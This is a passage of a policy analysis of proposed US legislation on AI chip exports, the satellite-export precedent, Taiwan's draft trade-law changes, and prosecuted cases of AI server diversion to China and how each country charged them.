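The two processes share a weakness, because a joint resolution to block a sale needs the signature of the president whose administration proposed it. In 2019 both chambers voted to block three arms packages for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three resolutions, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Congress would have even less time to block a chip sale. The House text requires Congress to enact the resolution within the 30 days, and a president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider a bill.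 To leave time for an override, both chambers would have to pass the resolution in about two and a half weeks.

The review would probably stop very few sales by vote. Its value would come from the notice and certification requirements. Had it been in place, committees would have seen the 880,000 approvals before BIS granted them, and named officials would have had to explain their reasoning in writing.

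The Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) with four colleagues in April. It keeps the notice and the certifications, and lengthens the period to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away. It replaces the blocking resolution with a second class of "restricted" chips, for which BIS would have to deny every licence to a country of concern. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. Any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if it meets limits close to those of 3A090.

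The table shows how a sale to a Chinese company would fare under the current rules and each bill as introduced, once the initial freeze on licences had ended.

| Chip | BIS rules, December 2026 | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | Licence, because of a letter to NVIDIA | Licence, after notice to Congress | Licence, after notice to Congress |
| NVIDIA H200 | Licence, case by case | Licence, after notice to Congress | Licence, after notice to Congress |
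| NVIDIA B200 | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, after notice to Congress | Ban |
| A new chip with the H200's figures | Licence, case by case | Licence, after notice to Congress | Ban |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 (gaming card) | Licence exception, after notice to BIS | Outside the statute | Outside the statute |

The H200's density of 19.4 keeps it just outside the restricted class. The ban on new chips above the 3A090 limits is aimed at made-for-China products like the A800 and H800. The Senate text seems the stronger of the two for controlling the most powerful hardware, since a ban does not depend on a two-thirds majority against a president.

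### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The committee's text combined a review modeled on the one for arms sales with a ban of at least two years on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks' office announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the Senate had put a version into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. The House's draft had no comparable provision.

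By mid-November the White House had added terms on Chinese use of overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that House and Senate leaders, and finally the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the final 2027 defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress had not passed the bill. A day later the defence secretary was still pressing Congress over the military budget, and senators were still trying to remove unrelated provisions on Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

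Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so enactment is likely but not certain. A year earlier, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, Banks's previous chip bill, from the defence package after NVIDIA lobbied against it. The contents of the new measure are also unclear. Lau and colleagues describe the November draft as a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months. Banks's office lists notice and certifications to Congress among the provisions in the Senate's defence bill but mentions no power to block a licence, so the 30-day vote may not be in the final text.

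### The case for a separate category

Supporters begin with military value. Mast, in w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026), calls advanced AI chips "the cutting edge of warfare". If computing power helps decide wars, it makes sense to sell it through a process that legislators designed for weapons. Opponents can answer that a missile has one purpose, while the same accelerator can plan a strike, recommend films or search for new drugs. The military value depends on who owns the chips and how many they have in one place. This objection is strong against putting accelerators under ITAR, which would burden every buyer, but weaker against a statute, which can set its terms by buyer, as both bills do.

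Concentrated supply makes control practical. A handful of companies design leading accelerators, and nearly all of them rely on very few foundries, so a regulator can reach most of the world's production through a small number of firms. This is a reason to control the chips, but it does not show that they need a separate statute, because the dual-use entries already take advantage of the concentration through the foundry presumption.

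Taiwan's economy ministry says in a 聯合新聞網 news report, *出口管制擬升級？*, that the chips' small size and high value make smuggling and resale extremely hard to prevent. It adds that people have stripped or modified ordinary commercial chips for use in drones and missiles. A new legal category does not by itself make chips easier to find, so it helps only if it comes with duties that continue after delivery, such as keeping a register of owners or reporting each move.

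Reporting duties seem the best reason for a separate category. Under the EAR an accelerator stays subject to American rules wherever it goes, but its owner generally has no duty to tell anyone where it is. BIS can add reporting terms to a licence, but most sales to Europe or Japan don't need one. A statute could attach the duties to the hardware itself. The Chip Security Act, which leaders have agreed to put in the defence bill, would do this by requiring location tracking or inventory checks.

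BIS could perhaps achieve much of this by rule. It has already required laboratory tests for H200s, and under the November 2026 rule, as Kasanmascheff explains, the operator of a foreign data centre can need a licence if it starts using chips already on site to supply a Chinese company with large amounts of computing power. But rulemaking has limits, because BIS's authority mainly covers goods, software and technology. The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the Commerce Department license remote access, evidently because legislators doubted that the agency's current powers went far enough.

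### The case against

The first objection is that AI chips are ordinary commercial goods, sold in such large numbers that arms-style review of each sale would be unworkable if applied worldwide. Both bills avoid this problem by requiring their new licences only for countries of concern and by excluding chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The Senate bill also excludes ordinary central processors, whose memory and connection speeds are rising towards the House bill's limits.

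It is harder to keep the technical limits from becoming obsolete. Under the House text, officials could not change them until 18 months after the administration delivered its strategy, and then only if the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group drawn from several departments, approved by majority vote. The Senate text would make them wait 24 months and add a national security test. Both processes would be slow, given how far chips have moved past the 4,800 limit since 2022. The Senate's cut-off date would also produce odd results, since BIS could license an H200, with a TPP of nearly 16,000, for sale to China but would have to refuse a new chip with a TPP of 4,800.

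A legal category aimed at China can also disadvantage allies. Both bills create a "trusted United States person", an American company that meets security standards, keeps most of its computing power in the United States, limits ownership from countries of concern and undergoes yearly audits or attestations. Such a company could send accelerators to its own data centre in Vietnam without a licence, while a Japanese operator building next door would still need one. The bills require BIS only to "consider" extending the exemption to allies. American companies are easier to supervise, as supporters can point out, but a well-run Japanese operator could pass the same audit.

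The last objection is duplication. An exporter would have to check one list of countries for the statute and a longer one for the BIS rules. The product definitions would also differ. An RTX 4090 falls under 3A090 but would be outside both bills because NVIDIA sells it for gaming, while both bills would cover the H20, which is below the limits in 3A090. Large exporters can manage this with software and lawyers, but a small reseller might well get it wrong. The remedy is a shared definition that BIS maintains, with a minimum in the statute that BIS cannot lower.

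### What happened with satellites

Opponents of a statutory category often cite what Congress did to American satellite makers. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built communications satellite, crashed just after launch. Engineers from American satellite companies joined a review of the failure, and members of Congress feared that their advice had helped China build better missiles. The Clinton administration had meanwhile been moving the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, where the rules were looser.

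Congress reversed that move in the defence act it passed in 1998. From March 1999, commercial communications satellites were munitions under ITAR, and only Congress could change this. A European satellite containing a controlled American part needed State Department approval to be launched or resold. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing out the American parts and advertising their satellites as "ITAR-free". The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, sold such satellites to Chinese customers, who launched them on Chinese rockets. The restriction did not keep modern communications satellites out of China, and American suppliers lost the business of providing parts for them.

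In 2012 the State and Defense departments advised Congress that most commercial satellites could safely leave the munitions list. The defence act for 2013 restored the president's power to move them, and from late 2014 they were again under Commerce Department rules. Congress kept the ban on exports to China. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who voted for the 1998 law, tells this history in Townhall as a warning against the AI OVERWATCH Act. He stresses that the change took nearly 15 years because officials who recognised the damage could not repair it without another act of Congress.

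Industry figures from that debate put the American share of world satellite sales well below its level of the late 1990s, but they cannot show how much of the loss was due to ITAR. Customers ordered only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could move the share by several points. The telecommunications slump after 2000 hit the same companies, and European makers were improving anyway. The share also depends on whether the total includes government satellites, which foreign firms mostly could not compete to build. Surveys in which companies estimate their own lost sales are flawed because the respondents wanted looser rules. A better study would compare customers who had reason to fear ITAR, such as those planning a Chinese launch, with customers who did not. "ITAR-free" products are firmer evidence than any market share, because their makers gave the reason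 for them in the name.

The comparison with AI chips holds only in part, and it fails most clearly on scope. ITAR burdened satellite sales to France and Canada as well as to China, and American firms lost customers in friendly countries. The licence requirement in the AI OVERWATCH Act applies to a handful of hostile states and their companies. Congress kept the ban on China when it eased the satellite rules, so the precedent is a poor argument against a measure directed mainly at China. It would be a strong argument against moving accelerators to ITAR or against a worldwide licence such as the one in the March 2026 draft.

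Avoiding American law is also harder for a chip designer than it was for Alcatel. Alcatel could replace the American components in its satellites with European ones, but swapping components would not free an accelerator from the foreign direct product rule, since no leading foundry outside China works without American tools or software. Companies inside China are trying to make chips without them. Tiahrt reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, against more than 300,000 a year earlier, and blames the controls for the increase. However, the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power, and China was promoting its own chip industry long before 2022.

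The main question is whether China would slow that effort if it could buy American chips freely. If it would, the controls are giving Huawei a protected home market, as The Business Times puts the objection. If it would not, sales of H200s would add to Chinese computing power without delaying Huawei. Both versions of the bill sensibly order an official assessment of this question, but the Senate's ban would take effect without waiting for the result.

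The lesson from satellites that applies best to AI hardware is that writing technical categories into statute causes problems. Congress can reasonably decide that no president may sell the most powerful chips to China for a payment, but it is badly placed to decide which chips those will be in 2030. The bills partly address this by letting officials change the limits, but only after a long wait. It would be better to let BIS tighten the limits at once and require the committee vote and notice to Congress only for loosening them.

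### Taiwan's choice between two articles

Taiwan is having a similar argument, but its export rules have no equivalent of 3A090. Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act lets the economy ministry restrict "strategic high-tech commodities" and name the places to which the restrictions apply. China is one of those places, but 許 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster, in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, that the controls on China cover only 12 kinds of equipment for making semiconductor wafers. A Taiwanese company therefore needs permission under these controls to send China a polishing machine, but not to send it an AI chip.

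After several cases in which servers allegedly went from Taiwan to China, legislators including Chung Chia-pin proposed a new Article 13-2. It would name certain integrated circuits, key wafer materials, components and manufacturing equipment in the Act itself. Related changes would raise prison terms and fines, prohibit detours through third countries and require the state to confiscate illegal profits. The legislature's economics committee held a public hearing on the proposal on 2 November 2026.

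Lin Chin-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, agreed with the aim but thought the new article unnecessary. Lin argued that Article 13 already lets the ministry control semiconductors bound for China, so it could issue a longer list by public notice, including a special list of high-tech goods for China. Lin also identified the missing 3A090 and Russia's absence from the restricted places as gaps to fill, according to another Taiwanese press report of the hearing, 呂's *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體*. Other scholars agreed that notices would be more flexible. Wang Kuo-chen of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research said supply chains were changing ever faster and Taiwan needed rules that could respond more urgently.

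Lin is right about the list of goods. A ministry can revise a notice in weeks, and Taiwan would otherwise risk the problem that American satellite makers had. But a notice cannot create a crime, raise a maximum fine or order confiscation, and Lin's evidence shows that these matter. In the case involving the server maker Supermicro, the Southeast Asian buyer named in the orders bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Lin doubted that the Act's current fines would deter a trade of that size and wanted them to rise with the value of the goods. Lin also warned that the bill left out software and intangible technology. Officials now control these through international lists, and doing so may go further than the Act authorises. Fixing either problem would need legislation, though the changes could go into the existing articles.

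The ministry is preparing controls under the existing Act and has not committed to Article 13-2. It told reporters that Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States calls for extra measures to keep advanced chips from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and for export rules consistent with American ones, including the foreign direct product rule. The ministry also wants the controls to serve national security as well as prevent the spread of weapons, and to cover intangible technology.

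Notices also make it easier to keep Taiwan's rules consistent with American ones. BIS changed its treatment of AI chips twice in 2026, in January and November. If Taiwan wrote its own chip definitions into Article 13-2, its legislature would have to amend the Act after each American change, or exporters in Taipei would face two definitions for the same server.

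## How controlled servers have been diverted, and how the cases were prosecuted

The servers in the best-documented diversion cases held H100s, B300s or other accelerators far above the limits in 3A090, so it was rarely hard to establish that the hardware was controlled. Prosecutors say that someone lied about the buyer, and that the assembler or the chip designer believed the lie. The cases therefore help most in deciding which firms need supervision, and at what point in a sale.

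Few of these cases have gone to trial. Unless a defendant has pleaded guilty, the accounts below come from prosecutors, police and the companies, and the defendant is presumed innocent. The sample is also skewed because it includes only schemes that were detected. Estimates of total smuggling are higher. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about $1 billion in smuggled NVIDIA chips in the three months to July 2025.

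### Supermicro and the dummy servers

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment over servers from Supermicro, a California company that builds and sells AI servers under its own brand. They had filed it two days earlier, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a Supermicro co-founder, board member and senior vice-president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe the third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, as a broker and "fixer".

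According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had an unnamed Southeast Asian company order servers from Supermicro as though for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer. The buyer then had a logistics firm repack them and send them to China without a licence.

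The $2.5 billion that press reports usually give as the size of the scheme is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. Mint (2026) reports that most of it went on to China. The Justice Department's announcement ties only one sum to China, at least $510 million in shipments that left between late April and mid-May 2025, or about a fifth of the total. The value of what reached China over the two years could be anywhere between these two figures.

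Supermicro's compliance team wanted evidence that this buyer was the end user, and the company audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants supplied false papers and filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines already in China. They allegedly reused some of the dummies when the Commerce Department came to inspect, though the Justice Department describes this as an attempt and does not say that it worked. If the allegations are true, both visits were open to deception because a replica can pass a count of boxes and labels, but not a test that requires it to run.

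Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the dummies, and prosecutors describe encrypted messages about quantities and Chinese destinations. They did not explain in their announcement what first made them suspicious.

The alleged role of the insiders is more worrying than the dummy servers. An internal compliance programme, a firm's own system for screening customers and stopping suspect orders, relies on managers who want it to work. Here the people accused of deceiving the compliance team included a founder with a seat on the board. An outside auditor or regulator can challenge someone of that rank much more easily than an employee can.

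CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reported at the time that Supermicro was not a defendant. The company said the alleged conduct broke its policies. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, and the board began its own investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reported that Liaw had left the board by the day after the indictment. Each defendant faces three conspiracy charges. Liaw is on bail, and prosecutors listed Chang as a fugitive in March. Mint reported in November that the allegations had not yet been proven in court.

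Within two weeks the Justice Department charged three more people with trying to send Supermicro servers to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes NVIDIA as saying that the would-be smugglers "failed to clear our diligence process" and reports that, according to NVIDIA, they got no GPUs from the company. This is NVIDIA's own account, but successful checks like the one it describes rarely make the news.

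### Taiwan's 130 servers

In Taiwan the alleged insiders worked for the chip designer as well as the assembler. On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people. Eight face charges over the exports and one over a related movement of company money, as the Taipei Times (2026) explains. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives their positions:

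- a distribution manager at NVIDIA's Taiwan office
- two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch
- the chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor
- the president of Flying Tiger Technology, which sells servers
- a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out data-centre space
- the heads of a customs-clearance firm and a trading company

In August the authorities were still looking for another man, the person in charge of Flying Tiger.

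NVIDIA and Supermicro had rules that should have stopped the sale. A buyer of B300 servers had to be on NVIDIA's whitelist, document the end user and end use, and agree not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies had to inspect the site. Flying Tiger was on the whitelist, though prosecutors have not disclosed how it got there. It said it would put 130 servers in space it rented from Chief Telecom.

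The site had neither the electricity nor the bandwidth for them. A B300 server with the usual eight accelerators draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need nearly 2 megawatts, not counting cooling. Prosecutors say the defendants knew about the shortfall and hid it, and that the NVIDIA manager asked the company to approve the order on the basis that the verification was complete. Supermicro then agreed to sell.

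Flying Tiger received two servers and then 64 more, and all 66 went to China. According to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 travelled through Indonesia and 16 went directly. Of a final order of 64, eight reached China through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56, which were bound for a company in Japan, after noticing irregularities in the papers or goods. If each of the 74 servers that reached China held eight accelerators, 592 chips arrived. Prosecutors put the fugitive's illicit proceeds at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 for each of those servers.

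Customs seems to have been the only routine check that worked, though the sequence of the investigation is not fully public. *Taiwan reportedly expands AI server smuggling probe, searches Supermicro and listed firms* (Chen, 2026) describes a second round of raids at the end of June. Supermicro credited its cooperation with the authorities for the arrest of two employees, whom it now calls former employees. NVIDIA said it would work with Taiwan to resolve the allegations.

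Prosecutors spoke well of both companies, saying the defendants knew the companies had "rigorous internal control procedures". This fits the charge of breach of trust, in which the employer is the victim. But if head office accepts a site inspection on a manager's word, the rigor of the procedure depends on that manager. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including the NVIDIA manager.

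### Resellers inside the United States

When an assembler sells through a reseller, it may know only what the reseller tells it about the foreign buyer. The largest case of this kind concerns Earthmade Computer, a business near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted its owner, Greg Lui, on 29 September 2026 (Kovar 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*), and federal agents arrested him on 1 October.

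The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) values the servers at more than $300 million. Prosecutors say that Lui and others bought them in 2023 and 2024, named false end users, and used freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore to forward them to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that exporters needed no US licence to send such hardware to Malaysia or Singapore. No official therefore had to review the buyer before the goods left, and only the supplier could question the paperwork.

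One order shows how easily servers can end up somewhere other than the destination on their paperwork. Earthmade ordered 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million, and the packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, an associate of Lui's told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. At least one government thus had written notice of the diversion well before the indictment, which came more than a year and a half after the alleged scheme ended.

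The payments were a stronger warning than anything in the shipping papers. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shipping companies do not normally pay for AI servers. The supplier dealt only with Earthmade and would not have seen those transfers, but Earthmade's bank could have. Investigators eventually used bank records and emails to build their case. Newspapers and the trade press could not get a comment from Lui, and the Justice Department has not named the manufacturer.

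Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes three smaller cases from 2025 with similar warning signs, including those of ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor. ALX, a California company, was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips its owners allegedly smuggled. It also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. Janford, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip trade, allegedly ordered accelerators using fake contracts for buyers in Malaysia and Thailand.

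The third case, which the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper, involved at least $160 million of chips. The defendants allegedly used straw purchasers and warehouses in the United States, and some of the paperwork listed American customers as the end users. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so in such a case the supplier would have had no export to review. One Gatekeeper defendant has pleaded guilty, so the facts of this case are better established than those of the others.

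### Singapore's fraud charges

Acting on an anonymous tip, Singapore police raided premises on 26 February 2025 and charged three people the next day. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, then said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them to Malaysia. Officials were not certain whether the servers had gone any further because, he said, "we have no visibility beyond our borders" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Singapore asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

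By July 2026 the case had grown to four individuals and four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Three of the companies form the Aperia Group. Police say that between November 2023 and February 2025 Aperia's officers falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, told Supermicro twice in November 2023 that it would keep the servers and lease them to others.

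Any supplier would have found the leasing story hard to check, because a leasing company has no AI work of its own to describe and may not have customers yet when it orders the servers. A supplier could still have asked where the machines would run and who had agreed to house them.

Neither the minister in 2025 nor the police in 2026 said how many servers were involved. The police have not said that the servers reached China, and the charges do not require proof that they did. One defendant faces a money-laundering charge over a house worth about S$55 million, which police have barred its owner from selling.

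Singapore's investigators have also had trouble getting evidence from abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had produced little. Supermicro told reporters that it had been responsive. Prosecutors in a transit country depend on records held by the seller, in this case in California.

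### Megaspeed and the Entity List

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and NVIDIA partner, is under criminal investigation in two countries but has not been charged in either. U.S. authorities opened their investigation in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and NVIDIA put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took the lead in the U.S. investigation.

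Singapore had started looking into Megaspeed in February 2025. Its officials say they learned of the American interest only on 24 June, when BIS carried out a post-delivery check at the company. Police interviewed Alice Huang, a former chief executive, the same day and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that there was too little evidence that she had committed offences over the company's declarations. They warned her for playing down her role there and barred her from returning to Singapore. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

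On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on the Entity List. Two of the seven are Megaspeed companies in Singapore and Thailand, and others are in Malaysia. BIS will presume that it should refuse any licence to supply them. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that any diversion occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law.

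BIS can list a company because of risk, since a listing is meant to prevent the next shipment. This is a great advantage over prosecution, but BIS wasted much of it by waiting. NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, but its private list did not bind other suppliers. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, while the administration tried to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. It acted after a scandal over an affair between Alice Huang and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing calls groundless. The Justice Department has reached no conclusion about the suspected spying.

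Critics also questioned the listing's reach. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that the entries lack the usual footnote extending a listing to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. A BIS spokesperson replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to be right about accelerators, because its foreign direct product rule for AI hardware already covers every destination. The missing footnote could matter for other foreign-made data centre equipment.

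### The rack in Shanghai

Gigabyte, a Taiwanese assembler, learned from a bank loan that one of its racks was in China. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Chinese regulatory filings in November 2026 listed the serial numbers. Newsbricks (2026) reports that Gigabyte used them to trace the rack to a customer in Malaysia, which had received it as a sample in late 2025.

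Gigabyte said on 30 November that it had obtained all necessary export licences and that the contract forbade resale. US rules generally did not require a licence for Malaysia at the time, so the licences may have been Taiwanese. The company has not named the customer but says it is not one of the seven on the Entity List. It has demanded an explanation and promises to stop shipments and sue if it confirms a breach. It had received no formal inquiry from the Commerce Department. Nobody has established who moved the rack or when.

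Gigabyte's records were good enough to identify the buyer within weeks. Until the filings appeared, however, the no-resale clause was apparently its main protection after delivery, and the company made a few more small shipments to the same customer after the rack had gone. Gigabyte now plans to look more closely at buyers' origins and shareholders, which might have exposed a front company but would not have shown that a genuine customer had resold a machine.

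### What each country treats as the crime

Under section 4819 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully exports or reexports controlled goods without a required licence, or conspires to do so, faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against a Gatekeeper defendant cites this section. Prosecutors usually add other charges. Conspiracy to smuggle, charged in the Supermicro case, carries up to five years, and the smuggling and money-laundering counts against Lui carry up to 10 and 20 years respectively.

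BIS can act separately under civil law, where it does not have to prove intent. The Act lets it impose a penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. It can also revoke licences and bar a company from dealing in American exports. Morrison Foerster describes two recent settlements, neither of which concerned AI servers. One American maker of chip-design software accepted a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over sales to a listed Chinese organisation. A European company paid $1.5 million after its Chinese subsidiary transferred chipmaking equipment without permission.

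Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have to show that someone in Singapore lied. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, the same as the American export offence. A company can be fined, and the police give no maximum. Laundering the proceeds carries up to 10 years in prison, a fine of S$500,000, or both.

Taiwan's prosecutors brought charges of breach of trust and forgery because exporting AI chips to China was not a crime in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Three of the nine defendants are also charged with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, over false invoices and about NT$39 million of Albatron's money.

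Under the Foreign Trade Act, sending strategic high-tech goods to a restricted area already carries up to five years in prison, while sending them elsewhere carries only a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million under Article 27-2. Chung Chia-pin pointed out this difference in June 2026 and asked why China was not a restricted area for chips, according to udn's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026). Under the ministry's planned controls, smuggling AI servers and the latest chips to China would carry up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both.

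| | United States | Taiwan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offence in these cases | Conspiracy to export without a licence | Breach of trust and forgery | Fraud by false representation |
| What prosecutors must prove | A wilful plan to send controlled goods without the required licence | Betrayal of an employer's interests, or a false document | A dishonest statement |
| Does the destination matter? | Yes | Not to these charges | Not to these charges |
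| Longest prison term | 20 years | Five years sought | 20 years |
| Change under way | Chip-tracking bill in the defence package | Five years for the export itself | None announced |

Taiwan's plan would change what prosecutors have to prove, but it would not raise the five-year sentence they are already seeking in Keelung. At present, a dealer who bought servers openly and shipped them to China without deceiving anyone would have committed neither of the offences in that case. Singapore's fraud law has the same gap. The planned fine looks weak, though, at less than 0.5 per cent of what the fugitive in the Taiwanese case allegedly made.

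American law formally has the widest reach, but enforcing it depends on catching people. Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, and Singapore could detain its defendants because it had a local offence to charge them with. Matching export offences in the transit countries would therefore help, even if they carried shorter sentences than in the United States.

### Where control was lost

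All four of the main sets of charges involve false statements about the end user. Better forms would not necessarily have prevented this, because in the Supermicro and Taiwanese cases employees of the firms that relied on the forms allegedly knew they were false. The physical checks had different weaknesses. In the Supermicro case, inspectors visited a warehouse, where idle equipment looks normal. In Taiwan, comparing the proposed data centre's power supply with the order would have exposed the scheme.

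Most diversions were discovered late and from outside the licensing system, through a tip-off in Singapore, customs officers in Taiwan and a loan filing in Shanghai. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators in the American reseller cases worked backwards from shipping and payment records, months or years afterwards. No public account attributes a discovery to a device that reports an accelerator's location.

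The table shows where control allegedly failed in each case. A dash means that the authorities have made no public allegation about that point.

| Case | Assembler's staff | Distributor or reseller | Declared end user | Warehouse | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (US, March 2026) | Board member and general manager charged | Outside broker charged | Southeast Asian buyer sent servers on to China | Dummies stood in for servers | – |
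| Taiwan (August 2026) | Two Supermicro sales managers charged, along with an NVIDIA manager | Albatron's chief executive charged | Flying Tiger resold the servers | – | Site lacked the power and bandwidth |
| Singapore (2025–26) | – | – | Aperia Group and Luxuriate Your Life misdescribed their plans | – | – |
| Earthmade (US, October 2026) | – | Owner charged | False end users in Malaysia and Singapore | – | – |
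| Megaspeed (November 2026) | – | – | Declarations under investigation; BIS cites only a risk | – | – |
| Gigabyte rack (November 2026) | – | – | Malaysian customer's role unexplained | – | Rack appeared at a Shanghai site |

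## Comparing schemes that approve firms with schemes that approve shipments

In the Earthmade case, BIS had no licence application to examine. If dealing in accelerators at all had required approval, an official would have looked at the company at least once. Several governments already approve or register firms in sensitive trades, but most of those firms are chip designers, factories, arms makers or large buyers.

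Officials grant an ordinary licence, normally valid for four years, after reviewing a single sale, and they may know little about the rest of the exporter's business. When a government approves a firm, officials study the company and then allow many of its sales without reviewing each one.

### Approved chip designers and packaging companies

The American scheme closest to certification dates from January 2025. Foundries had asked for clearer rules on how to judge a customer's chip, because their contracts may forbid them to analyse the design file and the customer can have the silicon packaged elsewhere into a faster product. In October 2024, for example, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip like the one Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei processor.

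The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a presumption that companies can overturn using facts that someone in the supply chain is able to check. Suppose a French start-up orders a video chip from a Taiwanese foundry. Before November 2026 the foundry would have gone through these steps:

1. The foundry looks at its own manufacturing process. If it makes the chip at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip is a data-centre accelerator under 3A090.a.
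2. The foundry checks whether BIS has approved the designer. If it has, the foundry can rely on the designer's statement that the chip is below the limits.
3. An unapproved designer may still be "authorised". It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which are mostly American allies and partners. It can't have a parent in Group D:5 or Macau, and it must give the foundry information about itself to pass on to BIS.
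4. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry can turn to the finished package. The company that packages the chip can confirm that its transistor count is under the 30 billion limit. That company must be the foundry itself, working outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved OSAT.
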